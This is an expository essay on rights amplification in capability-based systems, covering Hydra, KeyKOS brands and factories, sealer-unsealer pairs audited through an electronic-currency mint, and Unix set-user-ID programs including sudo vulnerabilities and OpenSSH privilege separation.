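ENVRTS controls whether a capability can leave the domain it is in. A procedure that receives a capability without ENVRTS can use it and pass it to other procedures, but cannot store it in any object. The kernel destroys the domain when the call returns, so the caller knows that nobody has kept the capability. This matters when a user wants a procedure to change an object but wants the changes to stop when the procedure returns. Cohen and Jefferson worry that the procedure might share the capability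 with a "demonic user" who changes the object later. As with MDFYRTS, the template cannot supply ENVRTS if the caller has withheld it, so the caller can ensure that amplified rights end with the call.

ENVRTS protects capabilities but not information, so a procedure can still read the data, copy it into a new object and share that object. To prevent this, the caller has to confine the procedure by calling it through a capability without MDFYRTS, which stops the procedure from writing to anything it brought with it. Some procedures cannot work when confined. For example, Hydra's line-printer files had to write to a printer that the caller had not passed in. The Hydra group built one experimental file format that could run confined, but it needed a separate server process for each open file.

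### What a call cost

Changing between the small, separate domains in these examples carried considerable overhead, which Cohen and Jefferson blame on the hardware and "certain design flaws." Ideally, they write, even a square-root routine would run with only the rights it needs. In practice, users made a routine into a Hydra procedure only when the caller or the supplier needed protection, or when the routine was so large that the overhead did not matter.

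Wulf and colleagues report measurements from the spring of 1977. In a set of interactive tasks, calling a procedure through an object took 67 milliseconds on average, and returning from it took another 43. Most of that time went into building the new domain, and amplification accounted for little of it. Checking a capability against a template and producing the new one took about 2 milliseconds when programs used that operation by itself. Later improvements brought a call down to between 20 and 30 milliseconds, though *The Hydra System* gives over 35 for a domain change. In one series of calls to the file system, the file system's own code took an average of 49 milliseconds and the call mechanism took 89.

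The special rights were part of the reason calls were slow. A caller might want the kernel to remove rights from every capability a procedure brings with it, so the kernel had to copy all those capabilities into each new domain. Wulf and colleagues note that this ruled out some obvious ways to make calls faster.

The slowness of procedure calls also changed where checks took place. The file system's designers decided that a call for each read or write would be too slow, so they used procedures only for opening and closing files and sent reads and writes as messages to a server process. The kernel therefore checked a user's right to a file once, when the user opened it, and afterwards the connection to the server was enough. *The Hydra System* notes more generally that when domain changes are slow, programmers avoid them and write larger domains than the designers had in mind. An auditor then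 has fewer templates to find but more code to read behind each one. The amount of code was still manageable, since the file system and each of the file formats that ran beneath it came to about 2,300 instructions.

### How people used it

By 1981 Hydra's users regularly relied on amplification to keep other programs out of the representation of their types. Wulf and colleagues say that these users wanted well-structured programs, and that few people in a research environment were interested in restrictive security policies. Careful programmers tried to write procedures that worked without MDFYRTS or ENVRTS, but hardly anyone used confinement except as an experiment. Hydra's years of service are therefore good evidence that people could build real subsystems with templates, but much weaker evidence that the templates would have stayed private if somebody had tried to steal one.

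Wulf and colleagues came to think that some of the special rights, including ENVRTS, were "probably not worth the bother". Without ENVRTS, a procedure cannot store a capability in any object, even one that nobody else can reach, because Hydra could not tell whether an object was shared. The right to modify was also too coarse for directories. Users often want to protect a directory itself while allowing changes to its files, but removing the right from the directory's capability also removes it from every file that a program retrieves through the directory. *The Hydra System* adds that callers often found it hard to predict what a procedure would do without one of these rights.

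The new-rights field let an author give each procedure exactly the rights its task required, but authors gave most subsystem procedures every right, which was easier than working out which ones they needed. Wulf and colleagues doubt that this did any harm, since users have to trust the subsystem anyway. In a new system they would probably drop the field and automatically give a type's own procedures all rights to its objects, as the later system STAROS did. *The Hydra System* also suggests that this would be simpler.

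Granting full rights automatically would also be simpler to audit, because nobody would have to compare dozens of lists of rights. But the new-rights field would have been useful in the faulty Datafile-List. If that template's new rights had omitted MDFYRTS, the procedure could not have erased anyone's file, even if the user had not heard about the bug. With automatic full rights, only callers who know to withhold MDFYRTS are protected.

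## KeyKOS: brands that let a creator open the programs it made

Hardy and his colleagues began building KeyKOS at Tymshare in 1975 for customers who shared a machine but distrusted each other. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, 1992) dates the system's first production use to January 1983. *KeyKOS Documentation*, by Agorics, a company that later licensed the system, gives the date as 1981 and adds that KeyKOS processed credit card transactions. A new company, Key Logic, took over development in 1985.

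KeyKOS uses brands instead of templates like Hydra's. Whatever creates a program marks it with a brand, and can later use the brand to recognise the program and open it.

### Two keys to one program

KeyKOS calls a capability a key, and it calls a running program, together with its memory, registers and keys, a domain. An ordinary client of a program holds a start key, which lets the client send messages to the program but gives no access to the program's code or data. The program's code determines how the program responds to each message. Every start key contains one byte, fixed when the key is made, which the kernel delivers with each message. A program can therefore offer its clients different services by giving them keys with different bytes.

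A domain service key lets its holder read and replace the program's registers, its memory and the keys the program holds. The kernel carries out these operations, so the program's code cannot block them.

Anyone with a service key can get a start key from the kernel on request. Getting a service key from a start key requires a matching brand, which Hardy (1985), in *KeyKOS Architecture*, calls the "primitive KeyKOS rights amplification mechanism".

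### How a brand opens a program

Programs called domain creators make new domains. Each domain creator has a unique key, its brand, and puts a copy of this brand in a special slot of every domain it makes. A single program called the domain creator creator supplies the brands. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) describes that program's name as "unfortunate" but accurate.

Domain creators also hold a key to the domain tool, a kernel object that compares brands. For a program P and a brand b, the rule is:

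start key to P + b → access to the inside of P, if brand(P) = b

A domain creator accepts a start key from a caller, compares the brands, and returns a service key if they match, so it does not have to give its brand to anyone. In practice, the amplifier that people pass around is a key to the domain creator. The KeyKOS patent, *Computer security system* (Hardy, 1986), calls this a "two key system" because the caller needs one key to the domain creator and another to the program it wants to open.

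The patent gives repairs as one use. Suppose a supplier sells a tax program, and a customer's copy stops working:

1. The customer sends the supplier a start key to the broken copy.
2. The supplier passes that key to the domain creator that makes its tax programs.
3. The domain creator uses the domain tool to compare its own brand with the one in the broken copy.
4. The brands match, so the domain creator returns a service key, and the supplier can search the program's memory and registers for the fault.

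If a stranger sends the supplier a start key to someone else's database and says it is a broken tax program, the brands differ and the domain creator returns an error code. The supplier can still send messages to the database, as any holder of the start key can, but cannot look inside it.

Rajunas and colleagues say that modifying a program made in this way requires the mutual consent of its owner and the supplier. That is generous, because the customer "consents" just by letting the supplier have a start key. If the customer gave the supplier's printing service a start key so that it could fetch some text, the supplier could use the same key to read everything in the program. Anyone else with a copy of the start key could also give the supplier this access.

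The supplier can also keep its access after the repair, because a KeyKOS service key is an ordinary key, whereas Hydra's amplified capabilities normally disappeared when the call ended. The customer can end the access by destroying the program and reclaiming its storage, after which the kernel replaces every key to the program with an empty one.

A service also cannot tell from a matching brand what the sender of a start key is allowed to do. Suppose the tax program gives an accountant a start key whose byte allows only requests to view figures. The domain creator will open the program for that key just as it would for the owner's. If the supplier's repair service changes figures for anyone who sends a matching key, the accountant can use the service to make changes that the tax program would refuse. Hydra's kernel could reject such a caller by checking for a required right, but a KeyKOS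 service has to check the byte itself.

### What an auditor has to list

KeyKOS programs can copy any key they hold and pass the copies on. An auditor who wants to know who could open a given program has to look for several kinds of holder:

| Holder | How it can get inside the program |
|---|---|
| Anyone with a key to the program's domain creator | By also obtaining a start key to the program |
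| Anyone with the program's service key | Directly; many programs hold their own |
| The program's keeper, which handles its errors | The kernel sends it a service key when an error occurs |
| The space bank that supplied the program's storage | It can obtain keys to any storage it manages |
| The domain creator creator | It holds a key to the domain tool and issues every brand |
| Anyone with a key to Peek, a debugging object | Peek displays the machine's real memory |

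The first row can cover many holders of a key to the domain creator. In Hardy's patented design, each copy of the tax program starts with a key to the domain creator that made it, so one copy can open another if it gets a start key to that copy. The supplier can also ask for a key to the domain creator and pass it on. Hardy warns that it is "essential" to give such keys only to programs that trust one another.

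The brand should be easier to trace. Hardy writes in the 1985 paper that "presumably" only a program's creator has its brand. But the kernel lets programs copy their keys, so the auditor has to read the domain creators' code to check that they don't give copies of their brands to other programs.

To take the power back from one holder, the owner must plan ahead. The owner can give out a key to an intermediate object, much like Redell's caretaker, and later destroy that object. Rajunas and colleagues warn that this is unreliable if the two sides could exchange keys, since one may have sent the other a direct key. A more drastic method is to destroy the domain creator, which requires a special version of the key to it. Nobody can then use its brand to open the programs it made.

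In 1986 KeyKOS could not produce the auditor's list by itself. Rajunas and colleagues planned a database of which objects held keys to which others, including past connections, but had built only a prototype.

### How a customer checks a program without reading it

The tax program's customer wants to be sure the program will not send private accounts to the supplier, but the supplier does not want to show anyone the code. Hardy notes that even if the supplier did show it, customers can't usually inspect the logic of every program they use.

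KeyKOS handles this with a factory, a program that makes copies of another program and records which keys those copies will start with. A KeyKOS program can send data only through the keys it has, so the customer can rely on the record of keys instead of the code.

The supplier gets an empty factory from a system program called the factory creator, then installs the tax program and any keys it needs. Each key goes in as one of three kinds:

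- **Sensory keys** cannot write or send data, even indirectly. For example, a sense key lets a program read a collection of other keys, but the kernel weakens each one to a version that is also sensory, or withholds it.
- **Keys to other factories** let the tax program use what those factories make. Any ways out that those factories contain also count against this one.
- **Holes** are all other keys, because each might provide a way to send data out.

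The factory rejects a key that the supplier has wrongly described as sensory or as a key to another factory. The supplier then seals the factory, after which the supplier can't add more holes. In one version of the design, the supplier can still replace the tax program's code after sealing, which could change the customer's tax bill but could not create a new hole.

Next, the supplier gives the customer a key to the sealed factory. The customer needs a factory too, containing only the holes that the customer is willing to accept, which may be none. The customer passes the supplier's key to this factory, and the check proceeds as follows:

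1. The customer's factory sends the key to the one domain creator that makes all the factories in the system. If the brands do not match, the key does not lead to a real factory, and the check fails.
2. If they match, the customer's factory receives a service key to the supplier's factory. It uses this to fetch a key to the small program that keeps the supplier's list of holes.
3. The customer's own list-keeping program uses another brand comparison to confirm that the supplier's is genuine, and opens it.
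4. It compares the two lists key by key. The supplier's factory passes if S ⊆ C, where S is the set of holes on its list and C is the set on the customer's.

Without the brand comparisons, the supplier could write a program that imitated a factory and reported that it had no holes. The customer's factory avoids this by opening the supplier's factory and reading the list directly. This is safe because the supplier did not write the code that keeps the list.

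Rajunas and colleagues give the example of a factory containing a key to its owner's space bank. The factory's products could use that storage to keep copies of customers' data. The key is not on the customer's list, so the factory fails the check. When a factory passes, the customer has it make a copy of the program, using storage and processor time from the customer's allowance.

Like any bound based on topology alone, the check rejects some harmless programs. If the tax program reported only each use to the supplier, for billing, it would still need a hole. The customer would have to trust whatever received the reports or do without the program. The customer must also be careful about which keys to give the program later, because one of them could let it leak the customer's data.

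Even a program without holes might signal through timing. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledge that one program could keep a shared service busy while another measured how long it had to wait. They think activity by other programs would tend to obscure such signals, but they report no measurements. They attribute the most promising of these channels to the system clock and say that giving programs a simulated clock could close them.

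Hardy says that users have to trust only the kernel, the domain creator creator, the factory creator and the program that creates the list-keepers, and that they can test everything else. This list looks too short because it omits the space bank. A bank that gave the same page of memory to both the customer and the supplier would let data pass between them without any hole. Rajunas and colleagues count 25,000 lines of kernel code and another 25,000 lines outside it, including the official space bank and the program that authenticates users. Their count covers everything needed to enforce a security policy, so the factory check probably depends on less code. Hardy believed that the security of the basic architecture could be proved mathematically, but the patent contains no proof.

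### The brand and the home files license

To get extra power, a KeyKOS service has to call a domain creator and pass it a particular start key. The service then receives that power as a separate key, which it must choose to use. An auditor can find each of these calls in the service's code and follow what happens to the key afterwards. The Tymshare compiler, by contrast, used its license without any mention of it in the code.

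A file name was enough to direct the license at a file, but a brand can be used on a program only with a start key to that program. The user must therefore already have some access to the program, though perhaps much less than the service gains by opening it.

A brand can still be broad, as the license was, because it covers every program from one domain creator, and the service can open each of them completely. A supplier can limit this by using more brands. In the main version of the patented design, each new factory gets its own domain creator, so a key to the tax program's domain creator would not open the same supplier's payroll program.

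## Sealer-unsealer pairs, worked through an electronic currency

A KeyKOS brand opens a whole program, while a sealer-unsealer pair can open something as small as a single function, because the code that seals the box chooses what to put in it.

James Morris proposed the pair while working on the more general problem of how programmers could prove things about their code by reading only that code, whatever larger program it became part of. In *Protection in Programming Languages*, Morris (1973) writes that an undebugged program might as well be the work of a malicious enemy, even if the same person wrote everything, so he does not need to assume an attacker.

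One of his examples is a set of procedures for intervals. Each interval is a pair of numbers with the smaller one first. If a user passes in an ordinary pair such as (7, 3), the procedures give wrong answers. They could check every argument, but checking can take as long as the work. For instance, a procedure has to read a whole list to confirm that it is sorted, so using a fast search afterward saves no time.

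Morris's solution is a function called Createseal. Each call to it returns a new pair of functions, Seal and Unseal. Seal(x) returns a closed box containing x. Applying the matching Unseal to the box returns x, and any other operation on the box causes an error. Unseal also fails on anything that its own Seal did not make. The interval procedures can therefore seal each interval before handing it out and unseal it when it comes back.

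The protection depends on which of the two functions the programmer keeps private:

| Seal | Unseal | Morris's name | What the programmer can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | Seal | The contents came from the programmer's own code, and no other code can see them |
| Private | Public | Trademark | The contents came from the programmer's own code |
| Public | Private | Access key | No other code can see the contents |

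If the box contains a capability, opening it is amplification in Miller's sense, and the unsealer is the amplifier.

A sealer-unsealer pair needs neither a kernel nor encryption. *ocap money in scala*, by the GitHub user dckc (2011), builds one from a variable that only the unsealer and its matching boxes can reach. The unsealer empties the variable, has the box copy its contents there, and reads them.

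### A mint in sixteen lines

In *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000), Miller, Morningstar and Frantz used a sealer-unsealer pair to build electronic money in E, a capability language. They wanted to let people who distrust each other make contracts in software without designing a new cryptographic protocol for each one. E programmers write in terms of capabilities, and the language supplies the cryptography. According to C2 Wiki's *Rights Amplification*, E's sealers encrypt a box only when it travels between machines.

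A mint issues a currency, and purses hold it. Anyone with a reference to a purse can spend what is in it. The pseudocode below follows the E program reprinted in *The Need for Capability Policies* (Drossopoulou and Noble, 2013) and adds a line for reading a balance. Each condition after a colon is a check, and a value that fails it stops the whole operation with an error.

```
 1  makeMint():
 2      sealer, unsealer := makeBrandPair()
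 3      mint := object
 4          makePurse(balance: integer ≥ 0):
 5              decr(amount: integer from 0 to balance):
 6                  balance := balance − amount
 7              purse := object
 8                  getBalance():  return balance
 9                  sprout():      return mint.makePurse(0)
10                  getDecr():     return sealer.seal(decr)
11                  deposit(amount: integer, source):
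12                      take := unsealer.unseal(source.getDecr())
13                      take(amount)
14                      balance := balance + amount
15              return purse
16      return mint
```

`deposit` is the difficult part because it has to lower the balance of a different purse. Noble, Drossopoulou and colleagues point out in *Abstract Data Types in Object-Capability Systems* that this is easy in languages where objects of the same class can see each other's private data. A pure capability language does not allow that. If balances were public, anyone with a purse could set its balance to any number.

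The mint gives each purse a small function, `decr`, that can only lower that purse's balance. Any program with a reference to the purse can ask for `decr`, but receives it in a sealed box. Only the `deposit` code of a purse from the same mint can open the box.

Suppose Alice has 100, Bob has 0, and Alice wants to pay Bob 10. She makes an empty purse with `sprout`, moves 10 into it and sends it to Bob, who deposits the 10 into his own purse. She uses a new purse because if she sent Bob her own, he could take all 100.

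| Step | Alice's purse | Payment purse | Bob's purse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | 0 | 100 |
| Alice calls `sprout` | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| `payment.deposit(10, alice)` | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| `bob.deposit(10, payment)` | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

In the last step, Bob's purse gets the box from the payment purse and opens it with the unsealer. It calls the function inside with the number 10, which empties the payment purse, and then adds 10 to its own balance. Bob could not have called that function himself, because he needed the payment purse to get the box and his own purse's code to open it.

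Several things could go wrong when Bob makes a deposit:

| What Bob tries to deposit | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| 10 from a purse that belongs to another mint | Line 12, because a different sealer closed the box |
| 10 from a fake purse that returns an unsealed function | Line 12, because there is no box to open |
| −10 from the payment purse | Line 5, because the amount is below zero |
| 150 from a purse that holds 100 | Line 5, because the amount is above the balance |

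Each of these errors comes before line 14, so Bob's balance does not change. Bob can therefore trust a successful deposit by trusting only his own purse, not Alice or the purse she sent.

Without the check for negative amounts, Bob could sprout an empty purse and deposit −1,000,000 into it from his main purse. The main purse would gain a million and the new one would hold a debt of a million, which Bob could abandon. The balances would still add up to the same total, but Bob would have an extra million to spend.

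### The audit

The auditor wants to establish that transfers conserve the currency and that only someone with the mint can create more of it. The auditor can use a method from Morris, who calls an object local to a region of code if no expression outside the region ever has that object as its value. An object can escape only if the code passes it as an argument to an outside procedure, returns it to an outside caller, or stores it in a variable that outside code can reach. No general procedure can decide whether an object is local in every program, but this code is only sixteen lines long, so a person can check each case.

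| Name | Lines where it appears | What outside code can get |
|---|---|---|
| `unsealer` | 2, 12 | Nothing |
| `sealer` | 2, 10 | Nothing except the boxes it closes |
| `decr` | 5, 10; as `take` in 12 and 13 | A sealed box |
| `balance` | 4, 5, 6, 8, 14 | A copy of the number |
| `mint` | 3, 9, 16 | The mint, which goes to whoever called `makeMint` |

Only line 12 uses the unsealer, and it neither passes the unsealer on nor stores it. Morris's rule is that whatever comes out of Unseal must once have gone into Seal, so a property that holds for everything the code seals also holds for everything it unseals. Only line 10 seals anything, and it always seals a `decr`. So the unsealed value, `take`, is always the `decr` of a purse from this mint, even if a thief wrote the `source` object.

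*Cerisier* gives a formal version of this rule, in which each seal has one registered property. A sealed value is safe to share with an adversary only if its contents have that property.

Only lines 4, 6 and 14 set a balance. Line 6 runs only when line 13 calls it, because `decr` leaves the mint's code only in a box and only line 12 opens boxes. If line 13 succeeds, line 14 adds the amount that line 6 has just subtracted. For a total T and an amount a, the new total is

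T − a + a = T

Outside code can run during line 12, because a fake purse's `getDecr` can do anything, including start another deposit. But no balance has changed at that point, and the inner deposit finishes before the outer one continues. No outside code runs between the subtraction and the addition.

That leaves line 4, which sets the balance of a new purse. Purses call it through line 9, always with a balance of zero. Anyone who wants a purse with money already in it has to call `makePurse` directly, which requires the mint. Drossopoulou and Noble reach the same conclusion by inspecting the lines of the E program. They note that this assumes the total includes purses that nobody can reach any more. If Alice loses her only reference to a purse, its money is permanently out of circulation.

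The audit also shows a small exception to one of the mint's published rules, that nobody can affect the balance of a purse they don't have. Alice could call `getDecr` on her purse and give Carol the box. Carol can't open the box, but she can write a fake purse whose `getDecr` returns it, then deposit from the fake purse into her own. The money comes out of Alice's purse, which Carol has never held. This is hardly theft, since Alice has to hand over the box, but an auditor who wants to know who can spend Alice's money has to look for boxes as well as purses.

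### If the sealer or the unsealer escapes

Drossopoulou and Noble warn that a small change, such as adding a purse method that returns the unsealer, would undermine the mint's security. In this design the damage is limited. A thief with the unsealer and a reference to Alice's purse could call her `decr` directly and destroy her money without crediting anyone. This would break conservation of money but create none, because `decr` only subtracts. The thief could already have spent that money with the purse alone.

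A leaked sealer is worse. A counterfeiter could seal a function that does nothing, put the box in a fake purse, and deposit a million from it into a real one. Line 12 would open the box, line 13 would subtract nothing, and line 14 would add the million. Noble and colleagues compare the sealer to a public encryption key and the unsealer to a private one. The comparison fits Morris's access keys, but in the mint both the sealer and the unsealer have to stay private.

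The damage also depends on what is in the box. In a second design by Noble and colleagues, each purse is a box containing an object, and anyone who can reach that object can change its balance. A thief who got that mint's unsealer could set the balance of any purse they held to a million.

### Bugs inside the few lines

Readers can miss a bug even in a short program. In dckc's Scala version, the amount withdrawn must be less than the balance, while the original also allows them to be equal. Bob could then withdraw 9 of the 10 in the purse Alice sent him, but never the last 1. The test at the end of the program moves 50 out of a purse holding 1,000, so it does not reveal the bug.

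A version in Joe-E, a restricted form of Java, has a more serious problem. It needs no sealer, because Java lets one purse read and change another's private fields. As Drossopoulou and Noble print it, `deposit` refuses the transfer if any of these is true:

- the purses come from different mints;
- the amount is more than the source purse holds;
- the amount plus the receiving purse's balance is below zero.

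None of these checks rules out a negative amount when the receiving purse can cover it. Suppose a shop has 500 and lets customers send a payment purse and state how much to take from it. A customer sends an empty purse and the amount −10. All three checks pass, the shop's balance falls to 490, and the customer's purse now holds 10. The shop has become a confused deputy because it paid the customer from its own purse, which the customer had no reference to.

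Drossopoulou and Noble argue from the code that `deposit` preserves the total amount of currency, and in this example it does. Their audit was for conservation of that total, which a theft can leave unchanged. The shop could protect itself by rejecting negative amounts, but a check in `deposit` would protect every shop.

### What the language has to guarantee

The audit assumes that other code cannot read the mint's private variables. In ordinary Python, code that holds a function can inspect the variables the function captures from the enclosing code. A Python translation of the mint would therefore expose both the sealer and the unsealer to anyone with a purse, even if it matched the pseudocode line by line. Java has a similar facility, reflection, which Joe-E restricts.

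The audit also relies on one deposit finishing before another begins. Suppose a purse holds 10 and two threads each withdraw 10 from it at once. Both can pass the check on line 5 before either changes the balance. Both then set the balance to 0, and two other purses gain 10 each, so 10 has become 20. Threads could also cause errors in dckc's unsealer, because two calls would share one variable and Bob's deposit might charge Carol's purse.

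Toby Murray points out that capability systems differ particularly in how they handle concurrency, and that any analysis of these patterns must allow for those differences. Murray's Oxford thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties*, uses an automatic checker to find flaws that concurrent or recursive calls cause.

Purses on different machines raise a related difficulty, because line 12 needs an immediate answer from the source purse. People have traditionally used the mint as an example of why capability programs need calls that return an immediate answer. Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* gives a design that works without them.

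Finally, the audit assumes that `makeBrandPair` is correct. If its unsealer opened boxes from other mints, the sixteen lines would not keep the currency secure, so an auditor has to read that code too or rely on someone else's proof. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) presents a logic for proving that such patterns remain secure when they interact with unknown code, and its results were checked by computer. The logic covers languages with private variables, mutable data and concurrency, so it can handle conditions that an informal reading tends to miss.

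### Pairs in JavaScript

A JavaScript programmer can build a pair from a WeakMap, a built-in table that uses objects as keys. The sealer creates an empty object as the box and stores the contents in the table under that object. The unsealer uses the box to look up the contents. Noble and colleagues describe a mint that works much the same way, with a private table in place of the brand pair.

Morris tried something similar in 1973 with a protected list of marked objects, and found it "wildly inefficient". The program had to search the list at every access, and it could never free the memory used by any object on it. A WeakMap solves both problems, because lookups are fast and an entry does not keep its key in memory.

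In an ordinary web page, though, a script that runs first can replace the WeakMap's methods with versions that copy everything a program seals. Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language, prevents this by freezing the built-in objects. A JavaScript mint must also check that an amount is a number, as line 11 does. Otherwise a program could supply an object that converts to a different number each time, such as 0 in the subtraction and a million in the addition.

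The company Agoric maintains a JavaScript library for digital assets with mints, brands and purses. According to Agoric's *Purses and Payments*, assets move between purses only through a separate object called a payment, which the sender withdraws and the recipient deposits. The payment replaces Alice's sprouted purse and has a different type from her main purse, so a programmer is less likely to send the main purse by mistake.

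## Unix set-user-ID programs: named amplifiers with broad authority

A Unix user who changes her password has to change a file she has no permission to write. Unix handles this with the set-user-ID bit, a mark on a program's file that Dennis Ritchie devised at Bell Labs in the early 1970s. When anyone runs a marked program, the kernel lets it act as the file's owner instead of as the person who started it. The `passwd` program belongs to root, the account that may do anything on the machine, so it can write to the password file no matter who runs it.

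This is designed amplification, and the marked file is the amplifier, a close relative of Tymshare's home files license. An administrator can list every such program with one search of the disk:

`find / -perm -4000`

KeyKOS had nothing this quick in 1986. But the search doesn't limit what each program can do, because a set-user-ID program gets all of its owner's authority. `passwd` only needs to change one line of one file, but because root owns it, it can also erase the disk. The owner doesn't have to be root. A game with a shared score file can belong to an account that owns nothing else, so a bug in the game endangers only the scores. Many jobs do need root, however, including any that involve acting as another user.

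The caller, meanwhile, controls much of the program's surroundings, including its arguments, its current directory, some files that are already open when it starts, and its environment variables, which are named settings that can change how a program and its libraries behave. OSnews quotes Lennart Poettering, the main developer of systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, objecting that the privileged program runs in a context that unprivileged code has prepared.

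If the caller passes a file name, the kernel checks the program owner's permissions when the program opens the file, so Hardy's problem recurs. The program can switch to the caller's identity first, but its programmer has to remember to include that step, as with Tymshare's "switch hats" call.

### Sudo and its list of rules

Sudo is a set-user-ID program that runs other programs. An administrator writes rules in the `sudoers` file, such as one that lets Alice restart the web server as root. When Alice requests this, sudo checks the rules, usually asks for her own password, and runs the command. Mirch (2025), in *Sudo host option elevation of privilege*, notes that organisations use sudo to give people administrative powers without sharing the root password, and that sudo records its use in the system log.

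The kernel does not enforce the list of who may use sudo for what, so an auditor needs more than the program's name and that list. The kernel gives sudo root's authority whenever anybody starts it, and relies on sudo to read the rules and refuse requests they don't allow. Even a user with no rules at all can therefore make sudo run as root, on input he has chosen, until it turns him away.

Three flaws show how much depends on that code. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

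| Flaw | Entered sudo | Disclosed | Time in the code | Who could become root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-3156 | July 2011 | January 2021 | 9½ years | Any user, with sudo's default settings |
| CVE-2025-32462 | September 2013 | June 2025 | 11¾ years | Some users whose rules applied only to other machines |
| CVE-2025-32463 | June 2023 | June 2025 | 2 years | Any user, on systems that support a certain configuration file |

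The 2021 flaw was a memory error in which sudo copied the caller's arguments into a space that could be too small for them. One piece of code prepared the arguments and a later piece relied on that preparation, but the two ran under slightly different conditions. According to *CVE-2021-3156* (2021) by Qualys, the security company that found the flaw, even `nobody`, the account Unix systems keep for processes that should have almost no privileges, could exploit it. On the affected machines, anyone who could start sudo could therefore become root, whether or not `sudoers` listed them.

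CVE-2025-32462 was a flaw in how sudo chose which rules to apply, not a memory error. Organisations often send the same `sudoers` file to all their machines and limit some rules to machines with particular names. In 2013 sudo gained an option that let users list their own rules for a different machine. The documentation said the option was only for listing, but sudo also accepted it when running a command, and applied the other machine's rules to the local one. A programmer with full rights on a test server and none on the production server could therefore act as root on both. Sudo let the caller choose which rules to check, then used its own authority over the local machine to run the command. Mirch says the flaw went unnoticed for over 12 years, though by the dates it was slightly less.

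The other 2025 flaw was in sudo's option for running a command with a chosen directory as the root of the file system, so that every file name leads somewhere inside that directory. Starting with version 1.9.14, released in June 2023, sudo entered the caller's directory before it had finished deciding whether the caller was allowed to run anything. Sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller (2025), explains in *CVE-2025-32463* that an attacker could use this to make sudo load code of the attacker's choosing. Sudo looked for a system file under its usual name, but the caller had decided which file that name designated. Attackers have reportedly used this flaw against real systems, according to *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*, a notice from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA.

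Both of the 2025 flaws were in rarely used features. Mirch's team found them by deliberately studying options that few people use, and Todd Miller writes that the directory option does not appear to be widely used and will be removed. The 2021 flaw is harder to classify because it was in the ordinary handling of arguments, but only an unusual combination of settings exposed it. An administrator could not avoid any of the three flaws by not using the feature, since the caller chooses the options.

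### Is it enough to know where to look?

Two of the three flaws in sudo lasted for about a decade, even though sudo had better conditions for review than most programs. Its source code is public, it runs on nearly every Unix-like system, and its importance to security is obvious. In *Three years of Rusty sudo*, Schoolderman (2026) calls it mature and well written and praises a maintainer with decades of experience, although the paper was written for a project that is trying to replace sudo.

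Review can find flaws in sudo. Mirch's team looked in a neglected part of the program and found two serious ones. In late 2025 Joshua Rogers reported 36 problems with the help of a code-scanning tool, according to ZeroPath, the company that sells it. That figure is a count of fixes, many of them to features that most installations never use. Sudo was easy to find but hard to secure, because it contained a lot of code and a mistake in almost any of it could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

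One of Rogers's 36 findings shows a further weakness of starting with full authority. Sudo can email the administrator when something goes wrong. It tried to give up root's identity before running the mail program but did not properly check that this had worked. If something else on the system blocked the change, the mail program ran as root. Ubuntu's *USN-8092-1*, a security notice of March 2026, announced the fix. A program that starts with full authority keeps it if the attempt to drop it fails. If sudo had started with no authority and passed the mail program only the access it needed, the same kind of failure would have prevented the email from being sent.

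An auditor also has to consider code outside sudo. Schoolderman recounts that sudo once adjusted its help text to the width of the user's terminal window, but stopped because requesting the window's size could trigger a bug in Linux's Bluetooth code. An ordinary program can make this request without much danger, but it is riskier for sudo, which makes it as root.

### OpenSSH puts most of its code outside

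OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to Unix machines over a network, had a worse form of the same problem. The machine normally starts its server, `sshd`, as root, so `sshd` does not use the set-user-ID bit. But it needed root's authority throughout each connection while taking input from strangers on the internet. It used that authority to prove the server's identity with a private key, check passwords, create terminals, and start a session as the right user.

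*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the server into two processes. A small one, the monitor, keeps root's authority. The other, the worker (the paper calls it the "slave"), handles all the network traffic. Before login, the worker runs under an otherwise unused identity and can see only an empty directory in which it cannot create files. It has to send the monitor a request for anything that requires privilege.

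| What the worker asks for | What it gets back | When the monitor allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for setting up encryption | A suitable choice from a system file | Once, at the start |
| Proof of the server's identity | A signature, but never the private key | Once, at the start |
| A check on a user name | Whether that user may log in | Once, after encryption is set up |
| A check on a password | Yes or no | After the user name |
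| A check on a user's public key, and then on a signature made with it | Yes or no, each time | After the user name |
| A terminal | An open file | After login |

After login the worker may also repeat the first two requests, because the two sides can renew their encryption keys. The monitor tracks the connection's stage and shuts down if the worker makes a request that isn't allowed at that stage. An attacker who takes over the worker before login can therefore ask for a password check, as anyone who connects can, but cannot ask for a terminal.

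Each row of the table describes a small designed amplification. The worker gains one signature or one open file, whereas a set-user-ID program gains all of its owner's authority. The terminal is the closest to a capability, because the monitor opens it and passes it to the worker, just as the shell opens files and passes them to `cat`.

Login was the hard part, because the worker then has to become the user, and Unix has no portable way for a process without root's authority to change identity. The worker therefore hands its state, including the encryption keys and any waiting data, to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new worker, which takes on the user's identity and continues the connection. The new worker unpacks most of the old one's state itself, so damaged data does not harm the monitor.

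Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code on each side:

| | With root's authority | Without it | Share with root's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, including outside libraries | 8,391 | 17,589 | 32.3% |
| OpenSSH's own code | 3,403 | 10,360 | 25% |

The monitor itself accounts for only 900 of these lines. Most of the remaining privileged code handles authentication and cryptography. The split required changing about 950 lines of existing code and adding about 3,000.

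From the first row they estimate that two thirds of future bugs would not let an attacker gain privileges. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. That is doubtful, since code that interprets messages from strangers tends to go wrong in different ways from code that does arithmetic on large numbers. Their review of earlier flaws is better evidence. Privilege separation would have contained all five that they discuss:

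- an integer overflow in a function that processed network packets, which let a remote attacker become root without logging in;
- an error in zlib, an outside compression library, which might have allowed the same;
- an error in the handling of challenge-response logins, which also gave root to someone who had not logged in;
- an off-by-one error in the code for channels, which gave root to a user who had logged in;
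- an error in passing tickets for Kerberos, a network login system, which did likewise.

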